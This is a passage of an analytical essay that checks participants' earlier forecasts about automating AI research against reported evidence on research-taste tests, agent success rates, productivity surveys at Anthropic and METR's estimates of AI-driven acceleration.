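Detailed planning has changed more than most people expected. Anthropic tested how well a model chooses the next research step. If gentic.news is right that the score counts how often the model's choice beat the researcher's, the result adds to the evidence from *TasteVal*. In both tests, though, people had chosen the problem the model worked on.

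The participants were also too pessimistic about some obstacles. Two named deep reasoning, and neither expected it to improve much within five years. Since then, OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is far beyond what those participants seem to have had in mind. But a computer can check a proof, so this doesn't show that models reason equally well about ambiguous experiments.

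P6 thought it would be hard to automate a task like raising a model's test score from 75 to 80 percent by any method. Agents now do this regularly with small models. gentic.news reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 points. "Open-ended" can describe a task with a clear goal and a free choice of method, like P6's example, or one where even the goal is open. This may explain why the reported success rate seems to conflict with the two papers that reviewers rejected in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

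Novelty is the obstacle where the pessimists have the best case, although in *TasteVal* the human experts didn't invent anything either.

The practical obstacles that participants named remain. Some worried that inspecting an AI's work could cancel out the time it saved. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Three participants expected a shortage of compute to limit automation, and OpenAI now calls compute a gating factor.

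### Checking the 20 to 50 percent ceiling

P1's estimate that an assistant could raise productivity by 20 to 50 percent at most is the hardest forecast to check, because measures of productivity differ widely. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and gentic.news reports that the median answer was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview. Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merges about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

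Neither figure can be taken at face value. METR objected to an earlier Anthropic survey partly because its sample was small and because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Polling 130 people helps with the sample size but not with the calibration.

The code count has a different weakness, which Thomas Kwa examines in a LessWrong analysis that some of his METR colleagues disagree with. If every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and discussion, faster coding can only raise output so far. People who used to spend half their time on that other work could at most double their output. An eightfold increase must therefore mean that AI speeds up the other work too, or that engineers now merge a lot of code that takes less thought.

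Even a reliable figure for individual productivity wouldn't show how much faster research goes. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through individual productivity would take a gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that speeding up everyone's work about fivefold would be enough. It also suggests that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eightfold.

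METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with most of the acceleration. This estimate fits the lower conversions better than Anthropic's, which would imply a 40-fold productivity gain by October, and that is hard to believe. It also makes P1's ceiling of 1.5 look too low, because if doubling progress takes at least a fivefold productivity gain, a 1.5-fold gain could explain only a small part of the acceleration. P1 could still be right if the true acceleration is near 1.1, the lowest of METR's estimates, or if most of the gain comes from agents working alone, which P1 excluded from the ceiling. But METR found that AI helps mainly by assisting researchers, which P1's ceiling does cover.
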